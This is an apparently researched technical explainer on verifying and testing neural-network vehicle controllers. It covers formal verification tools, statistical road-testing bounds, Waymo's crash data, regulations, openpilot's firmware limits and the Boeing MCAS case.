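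The taxiing example comes closest to steering a car from camera images. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway from two metres off centre. The researchers therefore put an image generator in front of the controller, so that the combined network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. The verifier checks this combined network, and the proof covers every image the generator can produce within the given ranges, but not the other images that real cameras produce.

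Networks that are easier to verify can perform worse. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. One classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent the verifier could also prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range would not lead to a wrong answer. A wider version classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but the provable share fell to 60.3 per cent. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of images for the wider version, compared with 7 per cent for the first.

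Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect answers, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts range from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a tool whose author attributes them to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, finished second and had none. A false proof is more serious than a false alarm because it could put a dangerous controller on the road, whereas a false alarm wastes an engineer's time. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a much smaller program could check.

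### From one output to the whole drive

Suppose a verifier proves that a network never accelerates when the obstacle is 45 m away or less. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the network could output zero acceleration in every control period, satisfy the rule each time and still hit the obstacle. A property of each single output doesn't guarantee that a series of outputs is safe, unless someone also proves that any controller with this property keeps the car safe.

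*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a language of the same name that supports such a two-part proof. In their example, a car drives along a road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind. Its sensor measures the distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 m, and the controller uses the last two readings to correct the sideways speed. The goal is to show that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by no more than 1 per time step.

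Daggitt and colleagues proved this by induction in Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They assumed only one thing about the controller. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre,

−1.25 < output + 2 · current reading − previous reading < 1.25

The term 2 · current − previous predicts the next reading if the car keeps its sideways speed. The rule requires the output to bring the predicted position within 1.25 m of the centre. With readings of 1 m and then 2 m, the prediction is 3 m, so the output must be between −4.25 and −1.75. The verifier Marabou checks whether the network obeys this rule.

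The two proofs are hard to connect because they use different scales. The rule is in metres, but the network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625 and the lower half of the rule becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y > 2.75. Daggitt and colleagues call this missing link the embedding gap. Engineers who translate by hand have to write the rule separately for training, for the verifier and for Agda, and trust that all three versions mean the same thing. In Vehicle they write it once, in metres, and a compiler produces the other versions.

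In Vehicle, a person still has to find the rule. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that derives the rule from an existing safety proof. The method starts with a proven model that permits a range of actions in each state, together with the model's safe set. It then takes the formula that ModelPlex would generate for a run-time monitor and gives it to a verifier before deployment.

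In the braking example, the verifier would search the safe set, v²/12 ≤ d, for a speed and distance at which the network's acceleration violates the inequality that the run-time check uses. If no such pair exists, a car that starts in the safe set and behaves as the model predicts will never hit the obstacle, however long the drive, even without the run-time check.

Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle the squares in such inequalities. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Mosaic, that divides the inputs into pieces and replaces the curves with straight-line approximations. It passes each piece to an ordinary verifier, then checks any counterexample against the exact formula. For a cruise controller that follows a car at constant speed, Mosaic took between 47 and 300 seconds. The competition's specification format has since added nonlinear conditions, and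 its 2026 edition included a nonlinear cruise-control problem.

The method's hardest test was a set of eight networks that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 neurons and is used after a different previous instruction. Teuber and colleagues proved two of the networks safe when the other aircraft flies level, leaving aside the output that reports no conflict. The other six had thousands of unsafe regions. In one case, the pilot is already climbing when the network orders a descent, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, the researchers found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

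A network of 270 neurons is much smaller than the competition's largest, but here the proof has to cover the controller's full input range rather than small changes to one image. At present, verifiers seem able to prove much less about large networks than about small ones.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. The differences inside a network are usually far smaller, but they can determine whether an output falls just inside or just outside a limit.

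Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of this. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly. If its output met them only to within 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not treat a competing proof as wrong. They note that borderline cases may still change with the software that runs the network.

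Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter limit than necessary. If the car may accelerate at up to 0.92 m/s², a proof for 0.91 leaves a margin much larger than normal rounding errors. Some tools also account for rounding in their bounds. Neither measure helps if engineers compress the network after the proof, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. The compressed network is a different function, so it needs its own proof.

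### Repairing a controller that fails

When a verifier finds a counterexample, blocking the last bad command may not help, because the controller could have made the crash unavoidable several steps earlier. Retraining may remove the error but cause new ones elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more targeted repair called ReachECO.

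The controllers divide the state space into small cells and output one fixed action in each. They run as a digital circuit without floating-point multiplication. The procedure starts with a set of initial states and computes a box that contains every state the car could reach in one control period, then in two, and so on. If a box touches a forbidden state, the program looks for a different action that avoids it. If there is none, the program goes back one more step and searches again. A solver then combines the necessary changes so that each cell still has exactly one action, and verification resumes from the earliest step they affect. When a step adds no new states, the controller is safe for an unlimited time, provided the model is right.

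Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe in this sense. They also prove that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists among the actions it tries, as long as the bounds on the car's motion are tight enough to verify the repair and the solver doesn't run out of time.

In a cruise-control test, all five trained controllers needed repair, and ReachECO fixed and certified each one. When it was given the states that made a crash unavoidable, this took about 2 seconds and altered 8 per cent of the controller's behaviour by the paper's measure. Retraining the same kind of controller on the verifier's counterexamples took 25 seconds and altered 97 per cent. Without the information about unavoidable crashes, ReachECO took 19 seconds. The repaired controllers also had a higher average reward than the originals.

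Another controller, for a simulated car moving in two dimensions, had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The violation may have been a rare failure that the test runs missed, or the bounds may have been too loose. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent. All the test problems had few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the main remaining challenge.

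## The case for judging the controller by its behaviour in tests

Safety filters and verified networks both depend on knowing the distance to the obstacle. Suppose the cameras in the braking example measure 60 m when the true distance is 45 m. A filter would then permit a command of +2 m/s², because the car needs 47 m to stop after that command, and a network with a proven limit could issue it without breaking the limit. Half a second later, the car can no longer avoid a crash. The proofs are still correct, but in a track test the car would hit a dummy obstacle.

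A test runs the cameras, the network, the filter, the brakes and the tyres together, so it can reveal a fault in any of them or in the connections between them. It doesn't need a formal definition of safe driving, which would be hard to write for a junction where a police officer is waving cars through a red light. It also counts the crashes and injuries that people want to prevent. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, says in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that driverless cars should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a viral video or an isolated incident.

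### Kinds of test

A scenario test specifies a situation and a condition for passing, such as a dummy car 45 m ahead that the test car must not touch. Engineers can repeat it exactly and use it to compare two controllers. But a developer who knows the scenarios in advance can tune the car to pass them.

In simulation, a computer can run the braking example a million times at little cost, with different speeds, road surfaces and obstacle positions, without endangering anyone. The results are only as accurate as the simulated tyres, sensors and road users. In a replay of a recorded drive, for instance, the other cars repeat their recorded movements even if the controller brakes where the original driver did not.

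A search for failures uses each test result to choose the next scenario. The program might measure the gap left between the car and the obstacle, then adjust the sun angle or the road surface to shrink that gap until the car crashes. This can find rare failures much faster than random runs. But the share of runs that crash doesn't indicate the crash rate on the road, because the search favours scenarios likely to cause crashes. Finding no crashes doesn't prove that the controller is safe, and a controller that passes its tests can still fail verification.

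In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's real control computer sits in a laboratory, and a simulator feeds it sensor signals and receives its commands. This test catches timing faults, such as the long delay that made Weng and Yun's simulated car crash. A simulator that pauses while the network computes would miss such faults.

Road exposure means driving in ordinary traffic, usually starting with a trained person at the wheel. When that person intervenes, engineers can work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. Testing on roads is slow and puts other people at risk, but situations occur at their natural frequency, so dividing failures by miles driven estimates the real failure rate.

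### The rule of three

A car that has never failed may still have a high failure rate. Let p be the probability of a failure in one mile, and suppose that p is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

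n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper confidence bound and call the formula the rule of three.

NVIDIA's steering network drove ten miles of motorway without an intervention. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, this record is compatible with a rate as high as one intervention every 3.3 miles.

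Independence is a strong assumption. If a test fleet drives the same sunny streets every day, the bound applies only to those streets in sunny weather, however many miles the fleet covers.

### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a fleet has to cover

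n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound with one failure is roughly 4.7/n.

This only establishes a ceiling. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, since the relative error after x deaths is about 1.96/√x. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

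| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above, and it doesn't much affect the 8.8 or 11 billion, which correspond to nearly 100 deaths each. The objection matters more for cars that are far safer than human drivers. If the true death rate were half the human one, we would expect fewer than three deaths in Kalra and Paddock's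 simplest test, which is too few for the Gaussian approximation to work well.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive enough miles before release, even assuming a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of. Waymo alone now reports more than 200 million autonomous miles. Evidence about deaths can therefore now be gathered, but it comes from cars already carrying passengers on public roads. For a car not yet released, the mileage problem is as bad as it was in 2016.

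### After a software update

The 275 million miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Suppose a developer completes them without a death and then retrains the network. After the new version drives a million miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its death rate of 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

That is the strictest reading because it discards all the earlier evidence. The miles driven by the old version still count for something if the new version behaves the same way in most situations, but someone has to argue that it does. In hand-written code, an engineer can sometimes identify the function that changed and test the situations it affects, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. The developer can run both versions on the same recorded and simulated drives and compare their commands, but this shows only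 how they differ on those drives.

Improvements are hard to confirm for the same reason. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a 5 per cent reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. A developer who updates the software every few weeks could never show such a gain by counting deaths.

### Importance sampling

Simulated tests need fewer runs if they make dangerous situations more common and then correct the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one encounter out of 100,000, and the controller crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. It then crashes once per million encounters. Estimating this rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 crashes, so random simulation would need about 96 million encounters.

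Importance sampling draws the situations from a different distribution. Let f(s) be the probability of situation s on the road and g(s) its probability in the simulator. Every crash then counts with the weight f(s)/g(s):

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × (sum of f(s)/g(s) over all runs that end in a crash)

If half of the simulated encounters involve hard braking, each hard-braking encounter has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 involve hard braking and 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or one crash per million encounters, which is correct. Its margin of error is also about 20 per cent, but it takes 2,000 runs instead of 96 million.

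The saving depends on knowing f. If drivers really brake that hard once in 10,000 encounters, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the mistake.

It also depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in one ordinary encounter out of 100,000 and the car crashes. The true crash rate is then eleven times higher than the estimate, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary runs includes this failure. If one does, that crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to one in a thousand, which is far too high. A good sampler has to cover every kind of failure reasonably often, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

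Finally, the simulated car has to crash when the real one would. A simulator that doesn't model low sun can't reproduce the camera failure. Kalra and Paddock recommended accelerated testing and simulation to supplement road driving, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

### Waymo's crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, is the newest independent comparison with human drivers. It finds that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas between July 2021 and December 2024.

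It was difficult to count the same kind of crash for automated cars and human drivers. US rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents during manual driving, events that were not really crashes and two reports without a usable description, which left 736. The three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

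They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. These cars had driven 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, from about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles. The Waymo rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment, because they excluded 308 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample as unreportable. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if the researchers were wrong about roughly 139 of the 308. Across all companies, there was some mention of police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they judged unreportable. Adding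 that share of Waymo's 308 would still leave its rate about 44 per cent below the human one. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but misclassification seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The roads may explain some of Waymo's advantage. The study left out motorways for both Waymo and human drivers, but it compared Waymo's service areas with whole urban regions, so the San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can say how much this matters. The advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate, based on only two crashes, was slightly higher than the human one.

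Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Seven further crashes had an unknown level of injury. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would still be about 72 per cent.

The evidence is weaker for types of crash that happened only a few times. Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front only twice, 91 per cent below the human rate. They had three crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval runs from 62 per cent fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. Over a longer period and with a different benchmark, Waymo counted 7 injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 46 for human drivers. That is much stronger evidence if the benchmark is right, but it comes from the developer.

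No one died in the 50 million miles, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 6 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. The human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The study provides good evidence about ordinary crashes but almost none about deaths.

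The result also can't be applied to another developer. Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes while driverless, but it didn't publish comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate. Even for Waymo, the figure describes the whole car, including the validation layer that checks the planner's trajectories, so we can't tell from it whether the learned planner rarely makes dangerous mistakes or the layer catches many of them.

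Crash counts leave out other kinds of harm. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA points to driverless cars that pass stopped school buses or get in the way of emergency crews, and notes that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned developers about the second problem in July 2026. The article calls for manufacturers to state what a car may do in such situations, when it must stop and who can override it, and for regulators to test those limits. Behavioural testing would then rely on written rules again, at least for situations that people can list.

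Advocates also disagree about how good the results should be. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner of the campaign group Families for Safe Streets calls for cars that are ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse in any condition in which they may operate. The second requirement prevents good results on easy roads from hiding bad ones at night or in rain. Testing it requires enough miles in each condition, and Austin's two crashes in 555,000 miles are too small a sample to draw firm conclusions from.

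### Prescribed tests and safety cases

Regulators can set a test for the car to pass, or ask the manufacturer for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. In the braking example, one claim might be that the car never hits a stationary obstacle it had room to stop for. The argument could use the proof about v²/12 ≤ d, and the evidence would include track tests of the brakes and of the distance measurement. A safety case can combine proofs, run-time checks and tests.

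UN Regulation No. 152, the emergency-braking rule behind Lebioda and colleagues' test configurations, mainly prescribes tests. The car approaches at a set speed and must avoid the collision or slow down by a set amount. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also includes tests, such as one with a car that cuts in, but the authority audits the manufacturer's documents on how the system handles faults and hazards as well. Some UN rules also limit the steering itself. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles likewise supplements performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer, because the systems are so complex.

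The new UN rules for automated driving systems give the safety case a larger role. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers still have to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that their simulators are credible. The authority can ask for more tests if the evidence doesn't convince it.

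Regulation No. 185, one part of the package, is still subject to a six-month waiting period. The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, so the regulation can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027, and only if no more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

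In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which consist largely of tests. For the braking standard, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the stopping distances would stay the same whether a person or a computer drives. A stopping-distance test checks the 6 m/s² deceleration that the braking example assumes, but not whether the controller commands it in time.

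No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced that the agency would speed up work on the first such standards through a three-year, $5 million consortium. US law requires these standards to be objective, which favours tests with measurable results over a regulator's opinion of a safety case. The Transportation Secretary also wants to make safety management systems mandatory (Holland & Knight, 2026), so US rules may eventually include both tests and management systems. Meanwhile, NHTSA is letting Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under a temporary exemption.

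## Whether fixed limits can prevent a crash

The data model in the braking example allows accelerations from −6 to +2 m/s². A learned controller can stay within this range for the whole drive and still hit the obstacle, because the range includes 0 and the controller can keep requesting 0. No fixed set of accelerations, however narrow, can rule out a crash and still let the car drive.

### A proof for one car and one obstacle

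Let U be a fixed set of accelerations, and let the car move at speed v toward a stationary obstacle at distance d. Suppose U contains some value a that is zero or positive. Because the limit is fixed, the controller may issue a in every control period. After t seconds, the car has covered

vt + ½at²

metres. This is at least vt, so the car reaches the obstacle within d/v seconds. At 20 m/s and 45 m, with a = 0, that takes 2.25 seconds and five commands, all of which pass the check.

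The argument fails only if every value in U is negative, but then the car can only brake and can never set off. Even such a set doesn't guarantee that a moving car stops in time. If the gentlest permitted braking is 1 m/s², a controller that always brakes that gently needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s.

A tighter cap makes the crash later and slower. A car that starts from rest 45 m from the obstacle and keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² hits it after 6.7 seconds at 13.4 m/s. With a cap of 0.1 m/s², the car hits it after 30 seconds at 3 m/s. The state-dependent limit from the braking example prevents the crash because it tightens as the car approaches the obstacle.

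### Rate limits and rules across fields

A rate limit bounds the change from one command to the next, so repeating the same command always satisfies it. Rules across several fields, such as 0 < kT < 2 for the lane-keeping gain k and period T, exclude some combinations of values. But if a message contains the commands themselves, repeating one permitted combination that keeps the car moving is enough to cause a crash.

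More generally, if the check reads nothing about obstacles, any limits that let the car drive from one place to another also let it hit a stationary obstacle on that path. The check's inputs are the same with or without the obstacle, so it permits the same commands, even when the obstacle is far enough ahead that the car could have stopped.

This argument applies to limits on single commands, changes between commands and totals over many commands, and even to limits that depend on the car's own speed. To rule out the crash, the engineers must either keep the car from going anywhere or give the check information about the obstacle.

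If a message had fields for speed, distance and acceleration, an OCL rule could state the braking inequality across all three. This would be a state-dependent limit written in a schema language, but it would work only if the distance came from a measurement that the learned controller can't alter. A controller that fills in the field itself could write 500 m when the obstacle is 45 m away, and the message would still be valid.

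Rate limits can also delay braking. Suppose the deceleration may grow by at most 5 m/s² per second. A car at 20 m/s then takes 1.2 seconds to reach full braking of 6 m/s² and needs 45 m to stop instead of 33 m. Limits on the deceleration itself can also contribute to crashes, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found for adaptive cruise control.

### openpilot's firmware

The best evidence for fixed limits comes from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. It steers within the lane and controls the distance to the car ahead on more than 300 car models. A neural network trained on recorded driving predicts where the car should go, and conventional software turns this prediction into commands.

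These commands must pass through the panda, a separate device with its own microcontroller that sits between openpilot's main computer and the car's CAN bus. The panda's firmware enforces the limits.

comma.ai gives two main requirements in *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation. First, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. Second, the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely.

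The firmware meets the first requirement with a variable called `controls_allowed`. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the variable becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. While it is false, the firmware blocks openpilot's control messages.

To meet the second requirement, the firmware limits the commands themselves. In 2018, comma.ai told developers who wanted to add a new car to keep its acceleration between −3.5 and +2 m/s². Later code for individual cars stays close to these numbers. The control software for Toyotas uses −3.5 and +1.5 m/s², with a note that 2.0 would be allowed. The software for General Motors cars permits −4 m/s², but the two-second average should stay above −3.5. The extra braking helps on downhill slopes.

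The steering limit is a time. *Safety* cites two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control, and says the lateral limits translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways deviation of 1 m. If the sideways acceleration is constant, it is

a = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

In practice the acceleration takes time to build up, so it has to exceed 2.5 m/s² at some point to move the car 1 m in 0.9 seconds.

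The firmware's steering limits depend on the commands the car accepts. For cars that accept a steering torque, the firmware limits both the torque and how quickly it may rise. The Toyota software, for example, raises the torque by at most 15 units per message, to a maximum of 1,500, so reaching full torque takes at least a second.

Other cars accept a steering angle, and its effect depends heavily on speed. In a turn of radius r at speed v, the sideways acceleration is v²/r. If the limit is 2.5 m/s², the tightest turn allowed has a radius of 40 m at 10 m/s and 360 m at 30 m/s. One fixed angle limit would therefore be too loose on a motorway or too tight in town. In June 2025, comma.ai announced in *openpilot 0.9.9* that it had redesigned the angle check to give a consistent maximum sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at all speeds. The new check came with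 support for Tesla cars, and comma.ai planned to extend it to the other cars it supports with angle control.

The limits in the best example are not entirely fixed, because they depend on the car's speed and the position of the brake pedal. But they include no rule about the distance to an obstacle, so the general argument still applies.

The safety code is in *opendbc*, comma.ai's library for communicating with cars. Its documentation, in a copy from July 2026, lists these checks:

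- Unit tests exercise the safety logic for every supported car variant, and together they must run every line of it.
- An analysis tool looks for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of programming rules for critical software.
- A mutation test changes the code to find out whether the MISRA check notices.

The documentation for *panda* adds tests on the physical device, including more checks of the safety model.

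Tests that run every line of the limit-checking code can still miss a wrong limit. If an engineer types 20 m/s² instead of 2 as the maximum acceleration, a test that sends a command of 30 m/s² still runs the line that rejects it, and the test passes. Only a command between 2 and 20 m/s² reveals the mistake, so the tests have to include values just above and just below each intended limit.

None of these tests involves the neural network. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the network, and invites developers to change the model as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. *Safety* requires developers who change the safety code to keep the full test suite and pass it. comma.ai applies fixed limits on hundreds of car models, which is good evidence that they are practical. It is weaker evidence that they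 prevent crashes, because openpilot always requires an attentive driver.

### How much time the driver gets

Suppose the network suddenly steers as hard as the firmware permits. After 0.9 seconds, the car is 1 m off its path and moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. If the driver then counters with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car drifts another 0.6 m before it stops moving sideways. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it will cross the line. An alert driver can still recover on an empty motorway, but the car could hit a lorry in the next lane.

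Without a driver, the car would reach the middle of the next lane after 1.7 seconds, and the limit would not stop it from going further.

The limits on acceleration don't guarantee the driver any particular amount of time to react, because that depends on the distance to the obstacle. The table uses the braking example, with the car at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle. It assumes that openpilot holds a constant acceleration until the driver brakes at 6 m/s².

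| openpilot's acceleration | Latest moment for the driver to brake | Impact speed without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | after 0.4 s | 24 m/s |
| 0 | after 0.6 s | 20 m/s |
| −3.5 m/s² | after 1.6 s | 9 m/s |

Even the best command the limits permit only delays the moment when the driver has to act. Braking at 3.5 m/s², the car needs 57 m to stop. comma.ai's *Limitations* lists stationary vehicles in the lane among the things that can prevent the cruise control from working properly. It also lists abrupt braking, and explains that openpilot is deliberately limited in how hard it can brake.

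*Limitations* warns that openpilot may occasionally brake for no reason, and the limit also makes that braking gentler, which gives a driver behind more time to respond. An attentive driver can still brake harder in an emergency. A driverless car with the same limit would avoid some rear-end collisions but couldn't brake hard enough in the table's example.

The firmware can also simply block a forbidden command, because a driver is supervising. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that doing nothing is always a safe option in a level 2 system, which steers and controls speed under constant human supervision. If no driver is ready to take over, doing nothing can itself be dangerous. If a car travelling at 25 m/s stops turning in a bend with a radius of 300 m, it is 1 m off its path after one second.

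### The steering limits in UN Regulation No. 79

UN Regulation No. 79 sets rules for steering equipment, including systems that assist the driver. It requires that the driver can override such a system at any time by a deliberate action (UNECE, 2019). Overriding corrective or emergency steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, which is a torque of 9.5 newton metres on a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm. comma.ai's 2018 guidance was stricter and called for less than 3 newton metres.

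For systems that keep a car in its lane, the regulation caps lateral acceleration at 3 m/s² and lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, at 5 m/s³. If a car driving straight ahead builds up sideways acceleration at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s², it is 1 m off its path after 1.1 seconds. This is close to openpilot's 0.9 seconds, so both sets of limits give the driver about a second to react.

A cap on lateral acceleration can also prevent a car from staying on the road. At 30 m/s, a car limited to 3 m/s² can follow a bend with a radius of 300 m. If the bend tightens to 250 m, the car needs 3.6 m/s² and will run wide unless the driver intervenes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), which has since been superseded, the United Kingdom proposed letting lane-keeping systems exceed the maximum when they couldn't otherwise hold the lane, for example on a tightening curve.

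If there is no lane marking on one side of the car, the regulation also limits an emergency steering system to one intervention and 0.75 m of movement toward that side. The distance limit applies to the combined effect of many commands, so the system has to measure the car's movement to comply.

A car may repeatedly correct its steering based on lane markings, but it has to sound a warning if it does so twice within 180 seconds and the driver doesn't steer during the intervention. From the third intervention on, each warning has to last at least ten seconds longer than the previous one. Repeated corrections may mean that the driver isn't paying attention, in which case a limit that gives the driver a second to react is of little use.

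GlobalAutoRegs lists later amendments to Regulation No. 79 that took effect in 2024, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) now covers driver control assistance systems.

### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX took small permitted steps that added up to a disaster. The software had no learned component. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

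On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS could move the stabilizer only a limited amount at a time. According to the report of KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, quoted in Bellamy (2019), this limit rose to 2.5 degrees late in development, when MCAS was extended to lower speeds.

This limit applied to one activation. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilots move it back by r degrees. After n activations, it has moved

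n × (2.5 − r)

degrees in total. With r = 2, five activations move it 2.5 degrees from where it started, and ten move it 5 degrees, although no activation exceeds the limit. The KNKT findings that AirInsight reprints include the same problem. If the crew doesn't respond with enough trim, repeated activations move the stabilizer to its maximum deflection.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. KNKT identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, so the lack of a limit on repeated MCAS activation was only part of the cause.

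According to the KNKT report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Boeing's safety assessment did not consider multiple erroneous activations. The engineers considered an erroneous activation of only three seconds, which moves the stabilizer by up to 0.81 degrees. A full movement of 2.5 degrees takes more than nine seconds at that speed, and the simulator tests never included one.

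AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

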